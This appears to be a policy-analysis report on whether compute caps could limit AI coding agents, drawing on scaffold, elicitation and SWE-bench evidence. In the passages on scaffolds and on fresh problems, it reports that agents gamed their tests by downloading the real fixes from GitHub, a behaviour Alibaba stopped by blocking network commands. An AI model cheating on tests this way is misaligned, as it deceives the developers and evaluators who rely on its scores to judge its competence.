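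Figures for the largest companies are much less reliable. The newsletter Signal to Noise, in *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*, put post-training at 80 percent of frontier training compute in early 2026, but the number is second-hand. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) told a Cornell audience that November that complete frontier post-training was moving beyond the means of most researchers, much as pre-training had by early 2023. This supports a shift toward post-training, but not the 80 percent figure.

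Pre-training kept improving in the meantime. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses OpenAI's published measurements of its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which show continued progress at predicting code the models had not seen. Better data and algorithms reduce prediction error, as does more compute, so the measurements don't show how much larger the training runs became.

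Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning alone can improve models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make such large increases only because they started with so little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the extra training lets models take on harder tasks, which need more steps anyway, and that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast.

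The timing of recent progress is some further evidence that reinforcement learning is a source of agentic competence. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index had roughly doubled in speed around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The post suggests that both companies sped up when they adopted reinforcement learning at scale. AI assistance with research, which many people credit for Anthropic's acceleration, can hardly explain OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

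### What post-training needs from the base model

A model can learn from reinforcement only if it sometimes succeeds. If it never repairs the calendar bug, it never earns a reward, and training has nothing to strengthen. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning by the SkyRL project left a model with 8 billion parameters (8B) at 9.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified but brought the 32B model to 39.4 percent. Imitation partly avoids this problem, and SERA's data brought the same 8B model to 31.7 percent. Size still matters, though, as Together AI's data brought a 4B model to 43.0 percent and the 32B model to 59.4 percent.

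Tim Dettmers, one of SERA's developers, recalls that in 2024 small open models solved almost nothing on SWE-bench because they miscopied function names when they called tools. By the time Qwen3 arrived, open models could make mostly correct calls, and the lack of training data became the bottleneck.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the two stages interact in chess, where experiments need little compute. The researchers pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles with every move correct. A model's prediction error after pre-training predicted its score well after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pre-training also improved faster during that stage. The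 best division of compute between the stages changed as the budget grew, and for models with 20 million parameters the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, also improved faster during reinforcement learning when it had been pre-trained for longer.

Cursor found a similar pattern in coding, though software work is very different from puzzles with a single right answer. Its researchers gave three copies of a small Qwen coding model different amounts of continued pre-training, then identical reinforcement learning. Copies that predicted code with less error before reinforcement learning later earned higher reward.

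Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it reliable at what it could already do occasionally. In the chess experiments, the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts barely changed, which favors the second view. On hard puzzles, though, training brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before. Cursor's Composer 2 improved both on average and in the best of several attempts. If reinforcement learning mainly adds reliability, a limit on pre-training also limits what a developer can draw out later, but if it can add new abilities, a developer will be able to get more from the same pre-trained model by increasing the budget for reinforcement learning.

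### Which compute a cap should count

A cap that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler would do for reporting thresholds, would miss most of the compute used to train a model like Composer 2.5. Moonshot used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train Kimi K2, from which it developed K2.5. If K2.5 took at least that much, Cursor's further training to produce Composer 2.5 took around 10^25 FLOP or more. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed Composer 2.5 if it counted only pre-training, but would probably have prohibited it if it counted all training. Counting every stage would also make developers divide the allowed compute between reinforcement learning and the base model it depends on.

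A total of 10^26 FLOP still leaves plenty of room for both pre-training and post-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. By then, reinforcement learning had long since stopped being a minor part of training compute.

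A low cap on total training compute would do more, but it would not rule out agents either. Together AI trained a 4B Alibaba model to score 43.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, well above the 33 percent that GPT-4o scored in 2024. By the 6ND formula, Alibaba used about 9 × 10^23 FLOP to pre-train that model, just under the 10^24 cap that MIRI and Miotti propose. The model depended on a much larger teacher, so the result shows what people could build under such a cap while strong open models remain available. Without a teacher, they would have to use reinforcement learning on a weak base model, and the results for SkyRL's 8B model suggest that this is much harder.

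The existing open models are the reason for a separate limit on post-training, such as the 10^23 FLOP in MIRI's draft. Further training on the scale of Composer 2.5 would exceed that limit by a factor of about a hundred, and many of the reasoning stages of 2025 would also have exceeded it. But CoderForge used less than a tenth of the limit, even including the teacher model's compute, and the $2,000 version of SERA used less than a twentieth. The limit would therefore do much more to prevent developers from surpassing the best existing agents than from copying those agents into smaller models.

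For MIRI, which wants to prevent superintelligence, that may be enough. A tool-only policy would need a post-training limit of around 10^21 FLOP to stop projects like SERA. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep sixteen H100 chips unmonitored, and those chips can perform that many operations in less than a day. The limit would also catch larger projects that fine-tune models for translation or medical questions, because a FLOP count is the same whether the training examples are translated sentences or repaired programs.

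## Gains after training from scaffolds, elicitation and inference compute

Fine-tuning on recorded sessions raised Qwen3-32B's coding score by more than 20 points, using about a thousandth as much compute as its pre-training. Developers can also raise a model's performance without changing its parameters, by improving the scaffold, finding better prompts and tools, or letting the model attempt the same problem many times. A cap on training doesn't limit any of this, so a model that was a poor agent when its developer lawfully trained it can become a useful one later.

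### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare these improvements with a cap, we need to express them in training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic attempt. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP scores p on some test, and scores p* once someone adds a better scaffold. Let C′ be the training compute that the same kind of model would need to score p* without that scaffold. Then:

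compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One of their examples concerns a verifier, a second model that grades candidate solutions to mathematics problems so that the system can submit the best one. Researchers trained the verifier on feedback about every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by about 8 points. In the same experiments, about 200 times as much pre-training raised the score by 20 points, from 52 to 72 percent. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the 8 points are worth:

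200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The better feedback therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of about 8, and the fine-tuning took about 0.001 percent of the pre-training compute.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
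| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Imitating a stronger teacher model | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

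These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had an interest in showing their methods at their best. A huge gain can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on that test. One of their extrapolations gave a gain of 1.2 million on a set of mathematics problems, and they think some of these estimates are implausibly high. They also suspect that combining techniques gives less than the product of their separate gains.

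The gain can also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats it as a function of training compute, so a factor measured on a small model may not apply to a large one. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to predict how the gains would grow and described much of their work as guesswork.

Data are scarcest for agents. A model without a scaffold can't edit a program or click a button, however much compute went into its training, so C′ often doesn't exist. The figure in the table comes from short programming problems that a model can also answer in a single reply. On those problems, GPT-3.5 with the scaffold beat GPT-4 without it, although GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train.

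### Scaffolds

GPT-4 scored 2.7 percent on SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3 percent with a later one. Newer models have gained less. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose only tool runs commands, and 63.7 percent with Anthropic's own scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold could shift scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a weaker model.

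Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold, because the environments and token limits changed at the same time and Epoch AI gives no before-and-after scores.

Some reported gains may be noise, because the same model in the same scaffold scores differently from run to run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code) and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of problems, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On the other problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

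There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. It led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. Liu and Han also had to discard their early runs, in which the agents had web access. DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the actual fix from GitHub in 71 percent of their attempts. A scaffold with web access can therefore raise a score without making the agent more competent.

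More scaffold engineering doesn't reliably help. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold with the same model and found that later versions used nearly twice as many tokens without a matching gain in quality.

All of these tests involve repairs to existing programs, and scaffolds may matter more for open-ended work. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a whole program from scratch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 with mini-SWE-agent and 52.8 with Claude Code, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 and 52.3. The researchers got most of that improvement with a small scaffold of their own. Its most useful additions were dedicated tools for reading and editing files, and helper agents for jobs such as comparing the new program's behavior with the original's.

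### Elicitation

METR (2024) compared a series of agents built on GPT-4, using 195 tasks that ranged from fixing a server to answering difficult science questions. The simplest agent could only run commands and Python code. The most elaborate could also edit files, browse the web and view images. At every step it generated eight possible actions, a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings scored them, and the agent took the one with the highest score.

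| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simplest scaffold | 5% |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, simplest scaffold | 30% |
| The same model, METR's most elaborate scaffold | 38% |

METR found that OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. If that step took ten times the training compute, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, the post-training had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. At that rate of 25 points per tenfold increase, the 8 points METR gained with its own techniques were worth 10^(8/25), or about twice the training compute. This figure is very uncertain because the 8 points were within the margin of error. METR also tried only a limited set of techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service. On the other hand, it spent just a day or two looking for good prompts for the version without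 post-training, so that version's score of 5 percent may be too low.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) studied agents that build machine learning systems in competition with human entries. By far the largest improvement came from letting a model explore the files and run code itself, instead of only writing a script and receiving error messages. Adding search strategies, helper agents or parallel agents produced no significant further gain. Given the same time and the same model, a single session with a few tools matched or beat four published scaffolds on every leading model tested. One of those scaffolds did slightly better only with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, and the difference was within the margin of error.

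Once a developer has trained a model to use tools and someone has given it those tools, further elicitation seems to add little on tasks like these. Neither step needs much compute, so a developer could take both steps within a cap.

### Repeated attempts

A model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent that fails at a problem may solve it on another attempt. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) measured this effect by fine-tuning two small Qwen models on 400,000 sessions recorded from a larger model and testing them on SWE-bench Verified.

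| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| mini-coder, 1.7B parameters | 18.6% | 50.4% |
| mini-coder, 4B parameters | 26.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, without Olmedo's training | 4.0% | 25.1% |
| The teacher, Qwen3 Coder 30B | 33.2% | 67.4% |

By the 6ND formula, Alibaba used about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to pre-train the 1.7B model, assuming it used all 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3's training data. That is below even the lowest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP. Olmedo's fine-tuning added about 6 × 10^19 FLOP for each pass through the recorded sessions. With 100 attempts and a perfect way to recognize a correct repair, the fine-tuned model would match the 49 percent that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained with roughly a hundred times as much compute, scored in one attempt.

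Much of that hundredfold difference comes from better training methods and from the teacher. For a rough estimate of what the attempts alone are worth, we can compare the two mini-coder models. The larger has 2.35 times as many parameters, so it took about 2.35 times as much compute if Alibaba trained both on the same amount of text, and it solves 8.2 points more in one attempt. A hundred attempts add 31.8 points to the smaller model's score:

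2.35^(31.8/8.2) ≈ 28

This extrapolates a long way from two data points, but an older example also suggests a large gain. Davidson and colleagues cite results from DeepMind's AlphaCode in which a model that generated a million candidate programs per problem beat a model that had about 100 times as much training compute but generated only a thousand.

Running the attempts takes little compute. Olmedo's recorded sessions average about 14,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, leaving aside attention, 100 attempts by the 1.7B model take about 5 × 10^15 FLOP, which one A100 chip at top speed could perform in 15 seconds.

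Extra attempts mostly make the 1.7B model more reliable on problems it can already solve. It succeeded in 18.6 percent of attempts overall, but it never solved about half of the problems and succeeded in about 37 percent of attempts on the rest. If it had an 18.6 percent chance on every problem, it would solve practically all of them in 100 attempts.

The larger difficulty is knowing which attempt worked. A researcher can check with SWE-bench's hidden tests, but someone who reports a crash on February 29 doesn't have them. An agent could write a test that requests that date, but passing it wouldn't show that the rest of the calendar still works. Even a full set of tests can mislead. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers of three of the projects reviewed the agents' repairs and found many that had passed the tests not good enough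 to accept.

Without a reliable check, repeated attempts help much less. On question-answering tests, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that making eight attempts instead of one removed only about a quarter of the remaining errors. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, agents that made several independent attempts and chose one by their own measurements finished 6.8 percentile points below their best attempt. Computer use is harder still because some actions have consequences, so an agent ordering office supplies can't place the order 100 times and keep the best result.

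Reasoning models also use more inference compute, but within a single attempt. METR found that o1, a reasoning model, had a longer time horizon than GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of its time. Inference compute can't be the whole explanation, because the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat GPT-4.5 without long reasoning. More thinking eventually stops helping. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, moving GPT-5.4 Pro from its high to its highest thinking level made no measurable difference. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the point at which returns level off depends on the task.

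### What a test at release can show

A test measures what a model can do with the scaffolds and prompts that the testers tried. Someone may find better ones later, so the result is a lower bound on the model's competence. A regulator who tested GPT-4 with the scaffold that scored 2.7 percent on SWE-bench Lite would have concluded that the model was useless as a coding agent.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test models with the best techniques available and leave a buffer for future ones. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time, and treated a danger threshold as reached once the model passed half of the tasks. A compute cap needs a similar buffer because it allows every model below the limit without testing any. If the developer has released the parameters, nobody can withdraw the model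 when a better scaffold appears.

The buffer could be smaller if the gains shrink as developers train models for tool use, and some evidence suggests they do. Hu and colleagues report that OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold than mini-SWE-agent, added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified but only 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 4's. By 2026, elaborate scaffolds could even do worse than simple ones. The *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6 percent with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 percent with OpenAI's own Codex.

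The decline is partly due to better models having fewer failures left to fix. For this reason, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* warns against comparing raw gains between models with different starting scores, and says that an earlier version did so. OpenHands fixed 29 percent of the remaining failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, which is still a clear decline. But another scaffold on the same leaderboard, Tools, fixed 22 percent for the first model and 21 percent for the second.

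The benchmark has also become less informative. The best models now solve about 97 percent of it, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says it is increasingly contaminated. On ProgramBench, where models are far from a perfect score, the strongest models still gained 7 to 9 points from a product-grade scaffold. Both results fit a guess in the LessWrong discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* that reinforcement learning has already captured most of the easy gains on the kinds of tasks developers train for, while there may be more left to gain on messy work that is hard to check.

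Models under a low cap would usually be smaller and weaker than these, and the evidence on weaker models is mixed. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software repair tasks, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model they tried and by less than 3 with the strongest. With DeepSeek models, OpenCode's advantage was very small for the weakest, larger for intermediate ones, and less than a point for the strongest. In *HarnessX* (2026), a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters gained almost nothing from changes that helped stronger models. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5 nano's score fell by 68 percent when the model had to build its own tools as it worked.

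A model apparently needs some minimum level of skill before a scaffold can help it, and just above that level it can gain more than the strongest models do. Fine-tuning can supply some of the missing skill, as it did for mini-coder. A scaffold can also work with more than one model. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also cites a scaffold that researchers developed with a 4B Qwen model and then used successfully with 17 other models.

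### Limits on inference speed

Since inference compute can partly replace training compute, a policy could limit both, as Aguirre's proposal does. To see what a speed limit would have to be, consider DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the tests by Vals AI, its August 2026 version used about 764,000 tokens and four minutes per SWE-bench problem. If it still has 49 billion active parameters, that is:

2 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (7.64 × 10^5) ÷ 240 ≈ 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second

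This is roughly the top speed of a single A100 chip. It probably overstates the need, because an agent rereads the same text many times and the system can store the results of much of that work.

A limit on a service's total inference compute that was low enough to stop one coding agent would stop popular tools first. If 10,000 people use the same model as a translator and each receives 50 tokens a second, the service needs about 5 × 10^16 FLOP per second, or as much as 160 coding agents use. The regulator could instead limit each user's speed to, say, 50 tokens a second, including the text the model reads. A repair that now takes an agent four minutes would then take a little over four hours, but many people would still use the agent because they could leave it running overnight.

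Developers could also make their agents more efficient. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed token costs by a factor of 40 but the success rate by at most 8 points. In the ProgramBench experiments, automatically shortening the agent's history cut the text the models had to read by 54 and 77 percent and lowered their scores by only 4 to 5 points. Enforcement would also be difficult. A cloud company can limit its customers, but someone with a downloaded model and a few chips can ignore the rule. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored have enough raw speed for about 50 of these agents.

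A speed limit would be more useful against very large numbers of attempts or copies. A million attempts at one problem by DeepSeek-V4-Pro would use about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, they would take less than 13 minutes. Under a limit of 10^16 FLOP per second, they would take almost three months, although about 30 agents could still work at full speed.

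## The falling compute needed for a fixed coding or computer-use score

GPT-4o, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, solved 33.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which Alibaba released in February 2026, solved about 71 percent and probably took less than 10^24 FLOP to train. Small models are less competent in general than their benchmark scores suggest, particularly at using a computer, but useful coding agents can now be trained within the lowest proposed cap on total training compute.

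### Compute of the small open models

Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, from July 2025, is a mixture of experts with about 30 billion parameters. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the figures for Alibaba's general-purpose model of the same size, which has 3.3 billion active parameters and trained on about 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba built the coding model on that base, its pre-training took:

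6 × (3.3 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Alibaba then trained the model further on code, but it would have needed another 14 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters and activates 3 billion of them. According to Alibaba Cloud, its base model trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

NVIDIA counts 3.9 billion active parameters, which would make the total 3.5 × 10^23 operations. Alibaba Cloud says the base model took 9.3 percent as much compute to train as Qwen3-32B, which implies about 6.4 × 10^23, although that percentage may refer to chip time instead of operations. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a further stage of training on "trillions" of tokens of code and agent sessions. Even if the highest estimate is right, this stage would have needed about 15 trillion tokens, as many as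 all of pre-training, to bring the total to 10^24. Reinforcement learning adds an unknown amount of compute.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models that the AI company Poolside trained from scratch, each on more than 30 trillion tokens. The larger, Laguna M.1, has 23.4 billion active parameters and took at least 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Laguna XS.2 has 3 billion active parameters and took at least 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Poolside pre-trained XS.2 on 2,048 Nvidia H200 chips, which could finish a run of that size in about ten days at 30 percent utilization.

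Other developers publish the number of parameters but not the number of tokens. For their models, we can still calculate how much text it would take to reach each cap:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small | 24 billion | 7 trillion | 69 trillion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | 46 trillion | 463 trillion |
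| MiniMax-M2.1 | 10 billion | 17 trillion | 167 trillion |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 6 trillion | 62 trillion |

For comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. All four models in the table therefore almost certainly used less than 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, and gpt-oss-20b probably used less than 10^24.

MIRI's estimate of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b looks high for pre-training alone. *LLMs4All* (2025) lists 5.1 billion active parameters for the model, so OpenAI would have needed 163 trillion tokens to reach that total. Either reinforcement learning took a large share of the compute or the true figure is lower. If gpt-oss-20b received similar training for its size, it used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it may not fit under a cap of 10^24.

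### Coding scores at 33, 50 and 70 percent

OpenAI got GPT-4o's score of 33.2 percent with Agentless, a scaffold that takes the model through fixed stages of finding the faulty code, writing a repair and checking it. DeepSeek used the same scaffold for R1 and reported 49.2 percent in January 2025. R1 beat GPT-4o on similar terms with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a tenth of GPT-4o's. But many decisions that an agent would have to make itself are built into Agentless, so this comparison is better evidence of programming skill than of agentic competence.

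In May 2025, a small open model passed 33 percent as a true agent, choosing its own commands. According to *Devstral* (2025), by Mistral AI and All Hands AI, Devstral-Small solved 43.0 percent in one attempt with the OpenHands scaffold. Its headline score of 46.8 percent allowed up to three attempts. Two months later, Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B also passed 33 percent, with less than 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Olmedo lists it at 33.2 percent with mini-SWE-agent.

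The same Qwen model also passes the 50 percent test with a better scaffold. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran it five times with a scaffold called Simple Strands Agent and got an average of 51.4 percent. Their scaffold reports whether each command succeeded, shows the model what an edit changed, and rejects an edit that could apply to more than one place in a file. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) lists a score of 51.6 percent. A regulator who tested the model only with mini-SWE-agent would have put it 17 points short.

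OpenAI's open models show an even larger difference. OpenAI reported 62.4 percent for gpt-oss-120b, but the benchmark's public leaderboard lists 26 percent with mini-SWE-agent. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that in the leaderboard's logs, the model called an editing tool 860 times although the scaffold did not provide one. OpenAI had evidently trained the gpt-oss models to use certain tools and its own message format. To identify the tools, Mavrin ran gpt-oss-20b without any and recorded which ones it tried to call. With those tools and the right format, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4 percent, nearly matching OpenAI's published 60.7 percent.

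Several models reach 70 percent in published scores but not when tested with a common scaffold. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists a score of 71.3 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, but Vals AI measured 60.2 percent with mini-SWE-agent. MiniMax-M2.1, released by the Chinese company MiniMax in December 2025, is a safer choice for the 70 percent mark because the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives it between 70.4 and 74.8 percent with three different scaffolds. Its successor, MiniMax M2.5, scored 74.2 percent in Vals AI's tests.

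Qwen3-Coder-Next reached 70 percent with less than 10^24 FLOP in February 2026. Alibaba measured 70.6 percent with SWE-agent, 71.1 with mini-SWE-agent and 71.3 with OpenHands. Gupta and colleagues measured 72.4 percent in their own scaffold, 21 points more than the July 2025 Qwen model. The comparison between these two models is the cleanest in the series because both ran in the same scaffold and the newer one probably used less pre-training compute.

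| Score | First model of any size | First model under 10^25 FLOP | First model under 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025, in fixed stages, or Devstral-Small, May 2025, as an agent | Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, July 2025 |
| 50% | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, July 2025 |
| 70% | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | MiniMax-M2.1, December 2025 | Qwen3-Coder-Next, February 2026 |

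The last two columns give the latest possible dates, since a closed model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku may have qualified earlier.

For a score of 33 percent, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 50 in 14 months, or about thirtyfold a year. For 70 percent, it fell by a factor of at least 60 in nine months if Claude Sonnet 4 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is a speculative estimate. Both rates are far above the threefold yearly fall that MIRI cites for AI models in general. Part of the difference arises because the earlier models were general-purpose products from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no reason to look for the way to pass a coding test with the least compute, while the developers of small coding models were trying to do roughly that.

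By 2026, training compute was a poor predictor of coding scores. Grok 4 took about 900 times as much compute to train as Laguna XS.2, but when Vals AI tested both with mini-SWE-agent, Grok 4 scored 57.8 percent and Laguna XS.2 scored 55.2 percent. Laguna M.1, trained with about eight times the compute of XS.2, scored 57.6 percent.

### Fresh problems and narrow training

Memorized repairs or narrow training could inflate a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-rebench helps check for memorization by regularly collecting new problems from public projects. Its February 2026 set has 57 problems from 46 projects. Alibaba's code data for Qwen3-Coder-Next ends in September 2025, so the model can't have seen the solutions.

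The first column of scores below comes from runs with mini-SWE-agent and the second from SWE-rebench, which uses its own scaffold for every model in the table.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February 2026 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 65.3% | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 54.6% | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.1% | 54.4% | 16.7 |
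| Devstral Small 2 | 56.4% | 38.9% | 17.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.6% | 33.3% | 0.3 |

The two benchmarks differ in difficulty, so some decline is expected. The Claude models lost 10 to 13 points, and most of the small open models lost 17 to 20. If the Claude models' decline is due to harder problems, memorization and narrow training account for perhaps 4 to 7 points of Qwen3-Coder-Next's score. Without those points, the model would score below 70 percent but well above 50. With only 57 problems, a gap of a few points could also be chance. Qwen3-Coder-Next still solved more than half of the problems, which nobody could have trained it on, and came within six points of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

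Models can also cheat without memorizing anything. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba's agents learned to reconnect a project to GitHub and download its later history, which contained the answer. Alibaba reports that the cheating effectively stopped after it blocked any command containing both a repository link and a network access tool. Gupta and colleagues found a similar leak in SWE-bench Pro that raised some models' scores by up to 6.9 percent.

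Narrow training is a more serious problem for the smallest models. In *SWE-Spot*, Peng, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested Olmedo's 4B mini-coder on several kinds of work, using the same scaffold. It solved 18.8 percent of repair problems, slightly more than the 16.7 percent its teacher, Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, solved. But when asked to write a test that exposes a bug, it succeeded only 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.9 percent for its teacher. A regulator who looked only at the repair score would conclude that the 4B model was as useful as its teacher.

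Peng and colleagues also trained 4B models to specialize in one project at a time, by having them explain, extend, repair and test its code. These specialists did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini across the coding tasks. But the specialist in Django solved 24 percent of the Django problems and only 9 percent of those from the plotting library matplotlib. Training on the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified can therefore raise a model's score with little compute. Scores on SWE-rebench, which has 46 projects, are better evidence of whether small models make useful agents.

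### More work at run time

Some of the saving in training compute is offset by extra compute when the model runs. On SWE-rebench, Qwen3-Coder-Next processed an average of 8.1 million tokens per problem, compared with 1.3 million for Claude Opus 4.6. SWE-rebench's estimated cost per problem was $1.67 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and $1.12 for Opus. Alibaba found that reinforcement learning had raised the Qwen model's average number of turns per session from 50 to 130.

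OpenAI's open models can also spend more effort on a problem. SWE-rebench reports that high effort nearly doubled gpt-oss-120b's success rate in December 2025. Mavrin measured gpt-oss-20b at 53.3 percent with medium effort and 60.4 percent with high effort, both above the 50 percent mark. Devstral-Small scored 36.8 percent, more than GPT-4o, even when its developers limited it to 30 turns. Longer work at run time thus explains part of the improvement, but not most of it.

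A cap on training would not limit this extra work, which also needs little hardware. Almost 99 percent of the tokens that Qwen3-Coder-Next processed were text it had already read and stored, and processing the rest took very little compute.

### Computer use

The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained with about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, completed 22 percent of OSWorld tasks in October 2024 when it had 50 steps. In January 2026, *EvoCUA* (2026) reported 46.1 percent, also with 50 steps, for an agent with 8 billion parameters, which is more than half the human score of 72 percent. The gap between the two agents' scores is wide, though the comparison is inexact because the newer score comes from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

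EvoCUA-8B started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that can read images. If Alibaba built that model on a Qwen3 text model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the text training took:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Training on images and computer tasks adds to this compute, but reaching 10^25 FLOP would take the equivalent of another 170 trillion tokens. So by January 2026 at the latest, a model with this OSWorld score could be trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, though this one took more than 10^24.

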